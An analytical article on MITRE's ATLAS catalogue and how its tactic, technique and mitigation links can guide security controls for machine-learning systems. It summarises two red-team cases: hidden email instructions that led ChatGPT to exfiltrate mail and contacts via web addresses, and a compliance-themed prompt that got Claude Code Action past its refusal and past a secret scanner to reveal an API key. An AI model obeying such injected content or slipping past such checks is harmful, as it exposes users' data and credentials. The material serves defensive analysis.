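# Using tactic, technique and mitigation matrices to choose security controls for machine-learning systems

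## What tactics, techniques and mitigations are, and where the matrices came from

A threat matrix is a table that shows how attackers compromise a particular kind of computer system. Security teams use these tables to describe incidents in shared terms, plan test attacks and look for gaps in their defences. The best-known is ATT&CK, which is maintained by the American non-profit MITRE and catalogues attacker behaviour against conventional systems such as office networks, phones and cloud services. MITRE also maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), which applies the same design to attacks on systems that contain machine-learning models. These models are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

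Both catalogues have three main kinds of entry, which MITRE calls tactics, techniques and mitigations. A team with a limited budget might use them to decide which safeguards to put in place first for a machine-learning system, but how well that works depends on what the entries contain.

### One example from ATLAS

A tactic is the attacker's immediate objective. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) describe the tactic as the "why" of an attacker's action and the technique as the "how" in *MITRE ATT&CK*, their account of how MITRE designed that catalogue. Discovery is one of the sixteen tactics in the July 2026 release of ATLAS. At this point, an adversary "is trying to figure out your AI environment" (MITRE, *ATLAS*, 2026) before deciding how to act.

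A technique is a method an attacker uses to achieve one or more tactics. Discovery has nine techniques. In one of them, Discover AI Model Family, attackers work out what general type of model the victim runs, which helps them choose an attack and tailor it to the target. They may find the answer in public documentation. If not, they can send the model carefully constructed inputs and infer its type from the responses. Some techniques have sub-techniques, which are more specific forms of the same method. For example, Search Open Technical Databases divides into searches of journals, preprint repositories and technical blogs.

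A mitigation is a class of defensive measure that the catalogue links to the techniques it may prevent or detect. ATLAS links three mitigations to the technique Discover AI Model Family. One is Predictive AI Ensembles, formerly called Use Ensemble Methods, in which the system combines the answers of several different models into one. According to MITRE, using several models can mislead an attacker about which type is in use. The other two are returning less detail with each answer (fewer results, less precise numbers) and limiting how many queries a user can send.

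The renamed technique, Discover AI Model Family, applies to predictive models, which classify or score their inputs, and to generative models and agents. Two of its three mitigations, using an ensemble and returning less detail, now cover predictive models only. A company that runs only a chatbot could therefore use just the third, the limit on queries, as written.

Even "Limit AI Service Query Volume and Rate" is a mitigation that still has to be turned into a working control, such as a rule that caps each customer's key at a set number of requests per hour and that a named engineer maintains and tests.

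Security writers often use "TTPs" to mean tactics, techniques and procedures, where a procedure is the specific way a real attacker carried out a technique. The word "mitigation" has a somewhat wider meaning in ATLAS than in ATT&CK. For ATT&CK, Strom and colleagues define it as something that stops a technique from working or from having its desired outcome, and they give detection a separate field. ATLAS counts logging queries and tool use as a mitigation, although logging alone doesn't stop a technique.

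### The machine-learning terms

Six terms recur in the catalogue's entries on machine learning.

- **Training data** are the examples from which a model learns, and an attacker who tampers with them can plant a fault in the model before anyone uses it.
- **Model weights** are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts and that determine how it responds, so a thief who copies them, together with the model's design, has in effect copied the model.
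- **Inference** is the running of a trained model on a new input to get an output.
- **Prompt injection** is the placing of instructions in text that a language model will read, so that the model follows the attacker's wishes and not those of its operator or user.
- An **AI agent** is a system in which a model pursues a task over several steps and acts through other software.
- A **tool call** is the agent's request to that software, for example to search a mailbox, open a web page or run a piece of code.

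Prompt injection is related to an older attack, evasion, in which the attacker alters an input so that a model misreads it. *Threats through use*, part of a guide from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, gives the example of slightly changed traffic signs that may fool a self-driving car. It treats direct prompt injection separately, although both attacks use crafted inputs.

One ATLAS case study illustrates several of these terms. Researchers sent an email with hidden instructions, for example in white text on a white background, to an inbox that a user had connected to ChatGPT. When the user later made an ordinary request, such as a summary of the inbox, ChatGPT retrieved the email and followed the instructions. It made tool calls to collect mail and contact details, then leaked the data by opening web addresses that the researchers controlled. Each address stood for one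 character in one position, and the researchers reconstructed the text from their server's records.

In MITRE's breakdown of that attack, the technique of getting an agent to use its tools appears under two tactics. Under Privilege Escalation, it gave the researchers access to information and actions that only the victim's agent had. Under Lateral Movement, it passed the malicious instructions on to the victim's contacts. The catalogue separates techniques from tactics because the same method can serve different objectives. Strom and colleagues describe tactics as tags, with one tag for each of a technique's distinct uses.

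### A flat matrix and a three-way table

MITRE's matrix is a table with a tactic at the top of each column and the techniques that serve it listed below. The table does not include mitigations. To find them, a reader has to open a technique's page, which also gives examples of the technique in use.

In the undated notes *MITRE ATLAS*, Felipe Penha imagines the same material as a block with tactics along one edge, techniques along the second and mitigations along the third. Each cell is a triple of one tactic, one technique and one mitigation. Penha's example is the one above: Discovery, Discover AI Model Family and Use Ensemble Methods, or (AML.TA0008, AML.T0014, AML.M0006) in ATLAS's codes.

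That cell counts as filled because MITRE lists the technique under Discovery and links the mitigation to the technique. If either connection is missing, the cell is empty. For example, the cell would be empty if the tactic were Impact, since MITRE lists Discover AI Model Family only under Discovery. It would also be empty if the mitigation were Encrypt Sensitive Information instead of the ensemble, since MITRE does not link encryption to this technique. Penha calls the block "highly sparse" and attributes this to the framework's hierarchical nature. In the July 2026 release, more than 99% of the cells are empty.

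The block is a reading aid that MITRE does not publish. Penha concedes that it is imperfect but finds it simpler than the intricate navigation of the original. Its practical advantage is that readers can start from a defence. For example, the ensemble entry lists the eleven techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE links to it, six of which involve crafting inputs that fool a model. On the flat matrix, those eleven are scattered across several columns with nothing to connect them.

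Penha also writes that the published matrix "may be used to identify and prioritize security controls". It can help identify them, because a team worried about a technique can open its page and see what kinds of defence MITRE lists. Prioritising them is harder, because a filled cell records only that a link exists, and Penha offers no ranking. The people who built the first matrix for machine learning were more cautious about this use because of the format's original purpose.

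### From ATT&CK to ATLAS

ATT&CK grew out of internal research at MITRE, which from 2010 ran an experimental environment called FMX on a live part of its corporate network. One team imitated known attackers and another tried to detect them. Strom and colleagues report that the main measure of success was how well the defenders detected documented adversary behaviour. To score this, both teams needed a common list of behaviours. MITRE drew up the first version of ATT&CK for Windows networks in September 2013 and released it publicly in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. By 2020, MITRE had added versions for other operating systems, mobile devices, cloud services and industrial control systems.

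The format began as a way to describe attacks and test whether defenders could detect them. Its designers say that a team can also compare its defences with the catalogue, and that the gaps it finds are "useful as a way to prioritize investments". But in the same paper, Strom and colleagues warn that ATT&CK is not a checklist of things that all need attention, and that covering every technique is unrealistic. A team that has listed its gaps still has to decide which to close first.

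In October 2020, Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix for machine-learning systems with eleven other organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch, Airbus and the University of Toronto. They copied the structure of ATT&CK so that security analysts would not have to learn a second framework. Microsoft had surveyed 28 businesses, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Security analysts in particular tended to regard attacks on such systems as a future concern. MITRE's list of contributors to the project includes Blake Strom of Microsoft, who was the first author of the ATT&CK design paper.

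The 2020 matrix included only attacks for which there was evidence. Microsoft and MITRE seeded it with behaviours that they had vetted as effective against production systems. Mikel Rodriguez, who then directed machine-learning research at MITRE, argued in MITRE's interview about the launch that people who just try to imagine every possible vulnerability never get anywhere. The evidence also suggested that attackers combine phishing and other familiar methods with methods specific to machine learning. The matrix therefore showed both kinds of technique, with those specific to machine learning in orange and those taken directly from ATT&CK in white (MITRE, 2020).

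MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* called itself a "first cut attempt" and covered only known attacks. Its documentation listed several cautions, two of which affect the choice of controls. The matrix was "not prescribing definitive defenses at this point", though best practices were already under discussion for later revisions. It was also "not a risk prioritization framework", only a collection of known techniques.

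In 2021 more organisations joined, and the partners released a second version under the name ATLAS, according to Yee Wei Law. An update in November 2023 added attacks on generative AI and large language models, as Industrial Cyber reported in *MITRE and Microsoft add data-driven generative AI to MITRE ATLAS community knowledge base*. By September 2025, when MITRE's *Updates* (2025) announced new techniques aimed at AI agents, ATLAS had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 26 mitigations. In the July 2026 release, 14 of the 16 tactics still refer to a counterpart in ATT&CK, and the exceptions are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging.

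The caution about defences has largely lapsed. The oldest mitigation entries in ATLAS date from April 2023, and the catalogue now includes two ideas that the 2020 authors suggested. One is adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs designed to fool it. MITRE lists this as one way to harden a predictive model. The other is rounding off the confidence scores that a model returns, to make the model harder to copy. This now appears as advice to reduce the precision of numerical outputs.

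The July 2026 file still provides little basis for setting priorities. Each mitigation has a description, a category such as "Policy" or "Technical - AI", and the project phases in which it applies, but no information about its cost or how well it works. Techniques have a maturity label, which MITRE introduced in 2025 to grade the evidence behind each one. For example, Discover AI Model Family is labelled "Feasible", which means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The label is useful, but a bank or a hospital cannot tell from it whether anyone is likely to try the technique on its own model, or how much harm would follow if they succeeded.

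A team that wants to rank the candidates listed in ATLAS therefore needs information that the catalogue lacks: which techniques can reach its system, how much it would lose in a successful attack, and how much a given control would reduce that loss for the money.

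## How the matrix is built

MITRE builds ATLAS from accounts of attacks. Its analysts break each attack into steps, decide whether a step is a new technique, place it under one or more tactics, link mitigations to it and publish the result.

### Collecting attacks

According to Strom and colleagues, most of the material gathered in the first stage of building ATT&CK comes from public reports on organised hacking groups. Analysts add conference talks, blogs, social media posts, code repositories and malware samples. Since most incidents never become public, they also accept weaker evidence. The evidence ranges from behaviour publicly reported in a real attack, which is the strongest, to methods that red teams (testers who play the attacker) have published but nobody is known to have used in a real attack.

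MITRE has since tightened that rule. According to its *Contribute* page, MITRE does not accept hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations or behaviour that only red teams have used into ATT&CK.

ATLAS has a lower bar for inclusion, accepting techniques that have worked only in research, which MITRE labels "Feasible". Its case studies can come from "realistic red teaming exercises" as well as real attacks, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), a research centre that MITRE runs with private companies. MITRE also works with outside organisations to share anonymised incidents.

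Strom and colleagues foresaw catalogues like ATLAS, expecting builders to rely heavily on theory and red-team work where few attackers are active or nobody reports on them. They thought the result could be useful but would not call it an ATT&CK model. Because ATLAS does not require evidence that criminals have used an attack, defenders can learn about an attack before criminals take it up, but the catalogue also includes attacks that criminals may never use.

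### Breaking an attack into steps

One case study in the July 2026 file concerns Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's Claude model on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. In a laboratory set-up, researchers got Claude Code Action to reveal an API key, the credential that lets software use a paid service. MITRE divides the attack into eleven steps, numbered from S00.

| Step | What happened | Tactic |
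|---|---|---|
| S00 | The researchers studied the tool's code | Reconnaissance |
| S01 | They worked out that the agent's shell commands could run in isolation, without access to secrets, but its file-reading tool did not | Discovery |
| S02 | They found which events on GitHub would start the agent | Discovery |
| S03 | They wrote a prompt that looked like a compliance task | Resource Development |
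| S04 | They put the prompt in GitHub content that the agent would read | Initial Access |
| S05 | Claude treated the content as instructions | Execution |
| S06 | The compliance story got past Claude's refusal to print a recognisable key | Defense Evasion |
| S07 | Claude used its file-reading tool on a system file | Execution |
| S08 | The file gave it the API key | Credential Access |
| S09 | Claude printed the key without its usual prefix, so GitHub's scanner missed it | Exfiltration |
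| S10 | The researchers could get data out through web requests, GitHub itself or logs | Exfiltration |

Steps S07 and S08 describe the same file read, which MITRE counts once as the use of a tool and once as the theft of a credential. Strom and colleagues allow this in ATT&CK, where malicious web traffic on an unusual port counts as two techniques, one for the protocol and one for the port. They also tell analysts to record a technique only if the source reports it or the attack could not have happened without it. The number of steps still depends partly on how finely the analyst divides the events, so the eleven steps in this attack do not give a defender eleven separate chances to stop it.

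### Deciding what is new

Analysts then check each step against the existing entries. If nothing matches, they can create a technique, add a sub-technique to an existing one, or widen an entry to include the new behaviour. Strom and colleagues suggest comparing what the attacker achieves, how they do it, what they need in place and who uses the method. Analysts should also ask whether defenders would detect or stop the new behaviour differently. A behaviour that is carried out and defended against in the same way as one already in the matrix should usually go into the existing entry.

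One of the design paper's two examples is process injection, in which an attacker runs malicious code inside a legitimate running program. Many groups do this, and it differs enough from related methods, including in how defenders can detect it, to justify listing it as a separate technique. Its variants become sub-techniques.

ATT&CK has no separate entry for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a badly secured web form, although Strom and colleagues call it a predominant vulnerability in web applications. SQL injection exploits a software flaw to get into a system, which the technique Exploit Public-Facing Application already covers. The many ways of doing it also call for much the same detection and the same secure programming.

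A very common attack can therefore be one detail within a broader entry, while a rare one has several sub-techniques. Counting entries will mislead a team about where its risks lie.

### Adding tactics and mitigations

Analysts place a technique under a tactic according to what the attacker gets from it. In an example from Strom and colleagues, an attacker who deletes files to hide their tracks is using a technique under Defense Evasion, while one who deletes them to destroy data is using a different technique under Impact. Analysts can also add a tactic to a technique without an example of that use, if related techniques make it plausible. The list of tactics changes too. MITRE added Lateral Movement to ATLAS only in October 2025.

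When the Secure AI project began, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) planned to write new ATLAS mitigations from documented incidents. Each link between a mitigation and a technique has a short explanation, but MITRE often repeats the same one across several links. For model hardening, the same sentence appears under six techniques and sub-techniques that involve crafting adversarial data. Another sentence is repeated for the mitigation that gives a generative model written guidelines, where it covers five techniques, including AI Agent Tool Invocation. That sentence is about refusing to respond to unsafe inputs, so an engineer learns little from it about how to stop a harmful tool call. This repetition suggests that MITRE assigned some links in batches, so a team should read the explanation before relying heavily on a link.

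### Publishing

MITRE updates ATT&CK about every six months, but ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes this and other changes from the Secure AI project. New submission workflows let outsiders propose techniques, mitigations and case studies. The first "Rapid Response Report" was meant to speed up the analysis of new incidents. The project helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies.

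Cunningham and Dotter do not explain what evidence a proposal needs. They list the sixteen organisations that contributed to this phase, including five banks and several security companies. The new entries probably reflect what such firms encounter, which may differ from what a hospital or a small software company faces.

Frequent releases also make it important to record which release a team used. ATLAS dates the last change to each technique but not to the links between mitigations and techniques, so a team has to compare two files to find out which links are new. ATT&CK gives its entries version numbers, but Strom and colleagues class a change to a technique's mitigations as minor, on a par with a new reference, even though it may be the change that matters most to a team choosing controls.

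### The four relations in the file

MITRE explains in its specification that it publishes ATT&CK in an extension of STIX 2.1, an open standard for threat data. The ATLAS file is plain structured text. It contains the entries, followed by a long list of short records that each connect a source to a target. Four types of relation hold the content, and a fifth, "sequences", only sets the order of the columns. Here is one record of each of the four.

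| Relation | Source | Target | Other content |
|---|---|---|---|
| achieves | AML.T0014, Discover AI Model Family | AML.TA0008, Discovery | None |
| specializes | AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection | AML.T0051, prompt injection | None |
| mitigates | AML.M0006, Predictive AI Ensembles | AML.T0014, Discover AI Model Family | A short explanation of how the mitigation helps |
| employs | AML.CS0067, the Claude Code Action case | AML.T0053, AI Agent Tool Invocation | A description, the tactic (Execution), the step (S07) and the step it leads to (S08) |

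The "specializes" records matter when a team looks up defences. In ATT&CK, a technique inherits the mitigations of its sub-techniques. The ATLAS file links mitigations to each level separately, and the two lists can differ a good deal. MITRE links seven mitigations to prompt injection in general but only three to indirect prompt injection, where the instructions arrive in an email, web page or other outside content. Guardrails, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, appear only on the longer list, although a filter can be just as useful against a malicious email as against a typed prompt. Both case studies described so far use the indirect form. A team that looked up only the defences linked to that form would find logging, input and output validation, and red-team testing. It would need to look up the parent technique as well to find the other four.

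### Two lists joined together

An "employs" record includes the tactic that a technique served in a particular attack. A "mitigates" record has no tactic field, so MITRE links a mitigation to a technique regardless of which tactic the technique serves.

The three-way table of tactics, techniques and mitigations is, in database terms, a join of two two-way lists. Let *A* be the list of tactic–technique links and *M* the list of technique–mitigation links. The cell for tactic *a*, technique *t* and mitigation *m* is filled exactly when (*a*, *t*) is in *A* and (*t*, *m*) is in *M*. A technique with *p* tactics and *q* mitigations needs *p* + *q* records in the lists and fills *p* × *q* cells in the table.

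AI Agent Tool Invocation, for example, serves three tactics (Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement) and has twelve mitigations. Combining these fifteen records fills 36 cells but adds no information.

A control may help against one use of a technique and not another. For example, one of the twelve mitigations is to give an agent only the permissions of the person using it. This would stop a junior employee from escalating privileges by asking a company's agent for salary files they aren't allowed to open. It would do little against lateral movement in which hidden instructions make the agent email the user's contacts, because the user is allowed to send email. The file has one record for this mitigation and this technique, so the technique's cells under the two tactics look the same.

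MITRE could avoid this problem by dividing the technique, as it has done for other uses of an agent's tools. ATLAS has separate entries for using tools to collect data, harvest credentials, send data out and destroy data, each under its own tactic. The entries can have different mitigations, so MITRE can list segmenting an agent's components as a mitigation for sending data out but not for destroying it.

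Strom and colleagues let a sub-technique serve only some of its parent's tactics, but in the July 2026 ATLAS file every sub-technique has the same tactics as its parent. The AI Agent Tool Invocation technique has no sub-techniques.

This problem affects only the fourteen techniques and sub-techniques in the file that have more than one tactic. They include phishing, the use of valid accounts and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). For these, a team has to add its own note on which use of the technique each control would stop.

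The join also distorts simple counts. MITRE links the encryption of sensitive information to four techniques and sub-techniques, each with one tactic, so it fills four cells. It links user confirmation of an agent's actions to only three techniques, but one of them, AI Agent Tool Invocation, belongs to several tactics, so user confirmation fills five cells. Counting cells therefore ranks user confirmation above encryption, even though it is linked to fewer techniques. A team that compares defences by count should count techniques instead.

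### How finely to divide the defences

ATLAS has 37 mitigations. ATT&CK's list for company networks is similar in size and has barely grown, from 41 in March 2020 to 44 in October 2026. At the later date, MITRE also counted 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. Each mitigation is a broad class of controls, which keeps the list short enough to read and leaves the choice of product open, but the team still has to work out the specific control.

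Some mitigations are linked to many more techniques than others. MITRE links red-team testing to 33 techniques and sub-techniques, more than any other mitigation, and hardening an agent's memory to two. The larger number does not make testing the stronger defence, because someone still has to fix the weaknesses it finds.

MITRE has separate mitigations for setting the permissions of privileged agents and for having agents inherit their users' permissions. Both link to the same seven techniques and sub-techniques, so an engineer can't choose between them from the links alone.

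The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* page describes a far more detailed collection, with 2,206 mitigations from 47 documents. The researchers screened over 12,000 records and asked 104 experts for further suggestions. They used language models to help classify the mitigations and checked the results against human reviewers' classifications. Users can sort the collection by each mitigation's aim, how it brings about change, who carries it out and when, which risk it addresses and which stage of risk management it supports.

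The two totals are not directly comparable. The MIT collection covers mitigations for all kinds of AI risk, including ways to help society adapt, whereas ATLAS deals with attackers. The researchers also took mitigations from each document separately, so similar measures can appear more than once. A company could use the collection to find what a deployer, rather than a developer, might do about a given risk. It would be less useful to an analyst who has just seen a suspicious tool call and wants to stop the next one.

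More detail would also make a matrix harder to maintain. With 2,206 mitigations instead of 37, MITRE would have to judge about sixty times as many possible links, and many of the rows would probably be identical, as the two on agent permissions already are. The extra detail would not show which defence is better, either. The MIT AI Risk Initiative cautions that its repository shows which mitigations the literature proposes, not which ones organisations use or how well they work.

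### Other ways to arrange the attacks

The American standards agency NIST instead arranges attacks in a hierarchy, with levels for the type of machine-learning method, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It published this taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Apostol Vassilev, Alina Oprea, Alie Fordyce, Xander Davies and Maia Hamin (2026), as a draft on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft concentrates on agents and has two indexes, one of them new and specific to agents. NIST (2026) says the indexes allow precise references to individual attacks. NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of the "AI" it used in its earlier series.

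This arrangement suits a system designer who knows how the model learns and what an outsider could reach. The designer could start, for example, with an attacker who can alter the training data or one who can only send queries. ATLAS suits an analyst who is following an attack in progress and wants to know what the intruder might try next.

Training-data poisoning shows how much the choice matters. ATLAS lists it under Persistence, because a tampered model can give an attacker a lasting foothold. An engineer preparing a data set may not think to look there, and would find the attack more easily in a taxonomy with a category for the training stage.

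## Why most combinations are empty

The July 2026 ATLAS file lists 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 37 mitigations, which makes 16 × 101 × 37 = 59,792 possible triples. Only 250 of them are filled, a density of 0.42%. Counting the 77 sub-techniques as separate rows gives 105,376 possible triples, of which 404 are filled, a density of 0.38%.

More than nine in ten of the empty cells pair a technique with a tactic it doesn't serve, so no defence could fill them. The remaining few thousand include both sensible blanks and real gaps, and the file doesn't distinguish between them.

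### Counting the cells

The three-way table joins two of MITRE's lists. Not counting sub-techniques, one has 111 links between tactics and techniques, and the other has 199 between mitigations and techniques.

| Table | Possible cells | Filled | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics × techniques | 1,616 | 111 | 6.9% |
| Mitigations × techniques | 3,737 | 199 | 5.3% |
| All three | 59,792 | 250 | 0.42% |
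| All three, with sub-techniques | 105,376 | 404 | 0.38% |

The three-way table is much emptier than either two-way table. A cell in it is filled only if the technique is linked to both the tactic and the mitigation. Multiplying the filled shares of the two-way tables, 6.9% and 5.3%, gives about 0.37%, or 219 cells. The true figure is a little higher because the eight techniques with more than one tactic also have more mitigations, averaging four against 1.8 for the other 93. AI Agent Tool Invocation alone accounts for one in seven of the filled cells.

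Most of the empty cells, 55,685 in all, are empty because MITRE does not list the technique under that tactic. The other 4,107 cells, which include the rest of the empty ones, cover the 111 places where a technique is listed under a tactic, with one cell for each of the 37 mitigations.

| Type of cell | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technique not listed under the tactic | 55,685 | 93.1% |
| Technique listed under the tactic, mitigation not linked | 3,857 | 6.5% |
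| Filled | 250 | 0.4% |

Of the 101 techniques, 93 belong to only one tactic each, so fifteen sixteenths of their cells are empty whatever defences exist. Even if every mitigation worked against every technique, only 4,107 cells would be filled and 93.1% of the table would still be empty. Penha's explanation in *MITRE ATLAS*, that the framework's hierarchy makes the table sparse, is correct for this part of the sparsity.

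The 3,857 blanks that the hierarchy does not explain are the ones that matter to someone choosing controls. They are unevenly spread. Thirty techniques have no directly linked mitigation, and another 26 have only one. Six techniques have seven or more each and together account for a quarter of all the links. These six include prompt injection, training-data poisoning, crafting adversarial data, and two techniques in which an attacker misuses an agent's tools.

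### Five meanings of an empty cell

**The technique does not serve the tactic.** An attacker who reads a company's research papers learns about its models but damages nothing. MITRE therefore lists Search Open Technical Databases under Reconnaissance but not Impact, and all 37 of the technique's cells under Impact are empty. Most of the 55,685 empty cells are as harmless as these. A few may later be filled, because MITRE changes both the list of tactics and where it places techniques. Before it added Lateral Movement in October 2025, the table had no cell for recording that an attacker could use one compromised agent to reach another.

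**The control is irrelevant to the technique.** For example, deepfake detection does nothing to stop someone from overloading a model with queries. Many mitigations are this specialised, so irrelevance probably explains most of the 3,857 blanks. The irrelevant pairs can't be counted from the file because MITRE keeps no record of pairs that its analysts considered and rejected.

Some combinations are empty because the attacker is working where the defender has no control. In the attacks on ChatGPT and Claude Code Action, the researchers wrote their malicious prompts before they sent anything to the target. A company can't prevent someone from writing a prompt, and MITRE links no mitigation to the technique of crafting one. MITRE describes some techniques in AI Attack Staging, the tactic that covers preparing an attack on a model, as "thus difficult to mitigate" because attackers can perform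 them offline.

However, all six techniques under AI Attack Staging have at least one mitigation. One of these techniques is training a proxy model, a stand-in for the victim's model on which the attacker can practise. The attacker may train it on their own computer, but they commonly collect answers from the victim's model first. MITRE therefore lists limiting queries and giving less detailed outputs as mitigations for this technique. When a team cannot block a step directly, it can often still restrict what the attacker needs for it.

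**A combination can be empty because nobody has recorded the link.** ATLAS lists no mitigations for Exploit Public-Facing Application, in which attackers break in through a flaw in internet-facing software. Yet MITRE links vulnerability scanning to two other techniques that exploit software flaws, one to steal credentials and the other to get around security controls. For the first, MITRE explains that scanning finds and fixes flaws before attackers can use them. The same reasoning applies to a flaw in a public web application, so this blank looks like an omission.

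**Some mitigations are linked only to the parent technique.** For example, this is why guardrails have no link to indirect prompt injection. The July 2026 file has 106 blanks where a sub-technique lacks a mitigation that its parent has.

Some empty combinations are deliberate. One technique, publishing a tampered artifact for others to download, has separate sub-techniques for data sets, models and agent tools. MITRE links the mitigation of cleaning training data to the parent technique and the data set sub-technique, but not to the ones for models or tools, which makes sense because neither is training data.

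For prompt injection, by contrast, the blanks cannot all mean that a defence is irrelevant. Its three sub-techniques are direct, indirect and triggered injection, the last of which uses instructions that lie dormant until a later event sets them off. Four of the seven mitigations listed for prompt injection are missing from all three sub-techniques: guardrails, written guidelines for the model, training the model to behave safely, and controlling who can use it. Yet a defence that helps against prompt injection has to help against at least one form of it. Filling all 106 blanks, including the deliberate ones, would add 113 cells and raise the density with sub-techniques only from 0.38% to 0.49%.

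### How software reads a blank

The ATLAS file lists links and has no entries for empty combinations, so developers who use it in software have to decide what a missing link means. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) describes a tool that takes its rules from ATLAS. It defines the recorded technique–mitigation links as the "admissible structural dependencies", then translates each mitigation into evidence that an assessor can inspect.

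With this approach, two assessors with the same evidence should get the same result, and when MITRE publishes a new release, the tool's maintainers can regenerate the rules instead of editing them by hand. But if the catalogue doesn't record a link between a control and a technique, the tool treats the control as irrelevant to that technique. A company that scans its public web applications every night would get no credit for the scans against Exploit Public-Facing Application, because the catalogue does not link the two.

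A person reading the matrix can make the same mistake in a way that is harder to notice. If they open a technique's page, find no mitigations and move on, they have assumed that nothing can be done because MITRE lists nothing.

### Techniques with no mitigation at all

Of the thirty techniques without a direct link to a mitigation, two have mitigations on a sub-technique. One of these two covers harm outside the AI system, and MITRE lists defences only for its sub-technique on intellectual property theft. The other 28 have no mitigations at either level and are spread over twelve of the sixteen tactics.

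| Tactic | Techniques | With no mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Evasion | 15 | 8 |
| Resource Development | 10 | 5 |
| Credential Access | 7 | 3 |
| Discovery | 9 | 2 |
| Persistence | 9 | 2 |
| Initial Access | 7 | 2 |
| Collection | 4 | 2 |
| Reconnaissance | 8 | 1 |
| Execution | 6 | 1 |
| Exfiltration | 6 | 1 |
| Privilege Escalation | 4 | 1 |
| Command and Control | 4 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 29 because one technique appears under two tactics.

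Only six of these 28 techniques fall under Reconnaissance or Resource Development, the tactics that cover preparations attackers make on their own premises. The others belong to later tactics, with the most in Defense Evasion. One Defense Evasion technique is to get a model to include the attacker's links in an answer so that they look trustworthy to the user. This happens in the output of the defender's own system, where the defender could in principle check it.

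The most serious omission is probably AML.T0093, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, in which attackers put a malicious prompt where a model will later read it, such as in an inbox or a website comment. It appears twice in the table above, under Initial Access and Persistence. The attacks on ChatGPT and Claude Code Action both used it to get in. A team that starts from the point of entry, as many would, will find no mitigations listed for it.

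ATLAS contains defences that seem to apply. MITRE links guardrails to malicious instructions embedded in websites and to hidden prompts, which it advises decoding, inspecting and blocking. In the ChatGPT attack, the researchers hid the instructions in an email and then sent it, which MITRE records as two steps. MITRE lists guardrails against the hiding but not the sending, although a filter would act on the same email at the same moment in both cases.

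ATLAS also lists no mitigations for the technique of stealing passwords and keys from an agent's configuration. MITRE does recommend restricting access to stored configuration files, but as a defence against attackers who want to discover a model's system prompt (its standing instructions from the operator). The same restriction would protect a key stored in the same file just as well.

Other combinations are empty because ATLAS lists no suitable mitigation. In a reverse shell, a compromised machine connects out to the attacker's computer and takes commands from it. Researchers achieved this in a case study by registering an abandoned organisation name that other systems still trusted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and uploading a malicious model under it. A standard defence is to block unexpected outgoing connections, but none of the 37 mitigations in ATLAS is a general limit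 on network traffic. The closest is to separate an agent's components from one another. A team would have to look in ATT&CK for advice on blocking outgoing connections, or already know about this defence.

A person therefore needs to review any technique that has no listed mitigations. They may find a suitable mitigation under a neighbouring entry or in another catalogue, or they may find that the defender has no way to interfere with the attacker's activity.

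### Whether density means anything

Tracking the density from one release to the next would be a misleading way to judge how complete the catalogue is, as changes in the headline totals show.

MITRE's totals for September 2025 gave 15 × 66 × 26 = 25,740 possible triples without sub-techniques. By July 2026 there were 59,792, or 2.3 times as many. We can't compare densities because the September release notes don't include the number of links. At today's density, the earlier table would have had about 108 filled cells. If it actually had 150, the density would have fallen from 0.58% to 0.42% while MITRE added a hundred filled cells, and a reader who looked only at the percentage would think the catalogue had got worse.

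Most combinations are empty because each new technique adds 592 possible cells (16 tactics times 37 mitigations), but the average technique fills only two or three of them. The table gets emptier as it grows unless the new entries have more links than the old ones.

A change to the tactics can have the same effect without any new attack or defence. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic for company networks into Stealth and Defense Impairment, which raised the number of tactics from 14 to 15. With 222 techniques and 44 mitigations, the extra tactic adds 9,768 possible cells. If every technique from the old tactic goes under only one of the new ones, the number of filled cells stays the same and the density falls by a fifteenth. In October, MITRE counted five more techniques and the same 44 mitigations, which adds another 3,300 possible cells.

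ATLAS still has a single Defense Evasion tactic. If MITRE split it in the same way and put each of its fifteen techniques under only one of the two new tactics, the density of ATLAS would fall from 0.42% to 0.39%.

Some changes that would make the catalogue less useful would increase its density:

- Deleting the 28 techniques without mitigations would raise it to 0.58%. The catalogue would look fuller because it had stopped listing attacks that it offers no defence against.
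- Merging the four separate techniques for using an agent's tools, stealing credentials with them, sending data out and destroying data would raise it to 0.47%. The merged technique would have six tactics and twelve mitigations and would fill 72 cells, whereas the four fill 51 today. The 21 additional cells would all be pairings that MITRE does not make now. For instance, the theft of credentials through an agent's tools would go from one mitigation to twelve, simply because the others help against some different use of the tools.

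Density also leaves out attacks that MITRE has not listed, since a missing technique has no cells. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of looking ahead, and finds gaps in its treatment of harmful content, attacks that combine text with images or sound, and multi-agent systems. Cisco was presenting its own framework, and MITRE has since added many techniques, particularly for agents. But other researchers have found omissions too. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) searched the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports of harm from AI), the research literature and software repositories for threats missing from ATLAS. It lists eight from the incident database alone, including one involving harm to human life.

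Adding those threats as techniques would improve the catalogue but lower the density further. To follow changes between releases, a team would do better to compare the links than the density, and to check whether any technique that matters to its system has gained its first mitigation.

### How many links go unrecorded

Blanks in ATLAS have no label, so it is hard to estimate how many of them should be links. Two older MITRE catalogues, ATT&CK and CAPEC, give some idea of the scale because each contains references to the other. CAPEC describes general patterns of attack on software, such as inserting commands into a web form.

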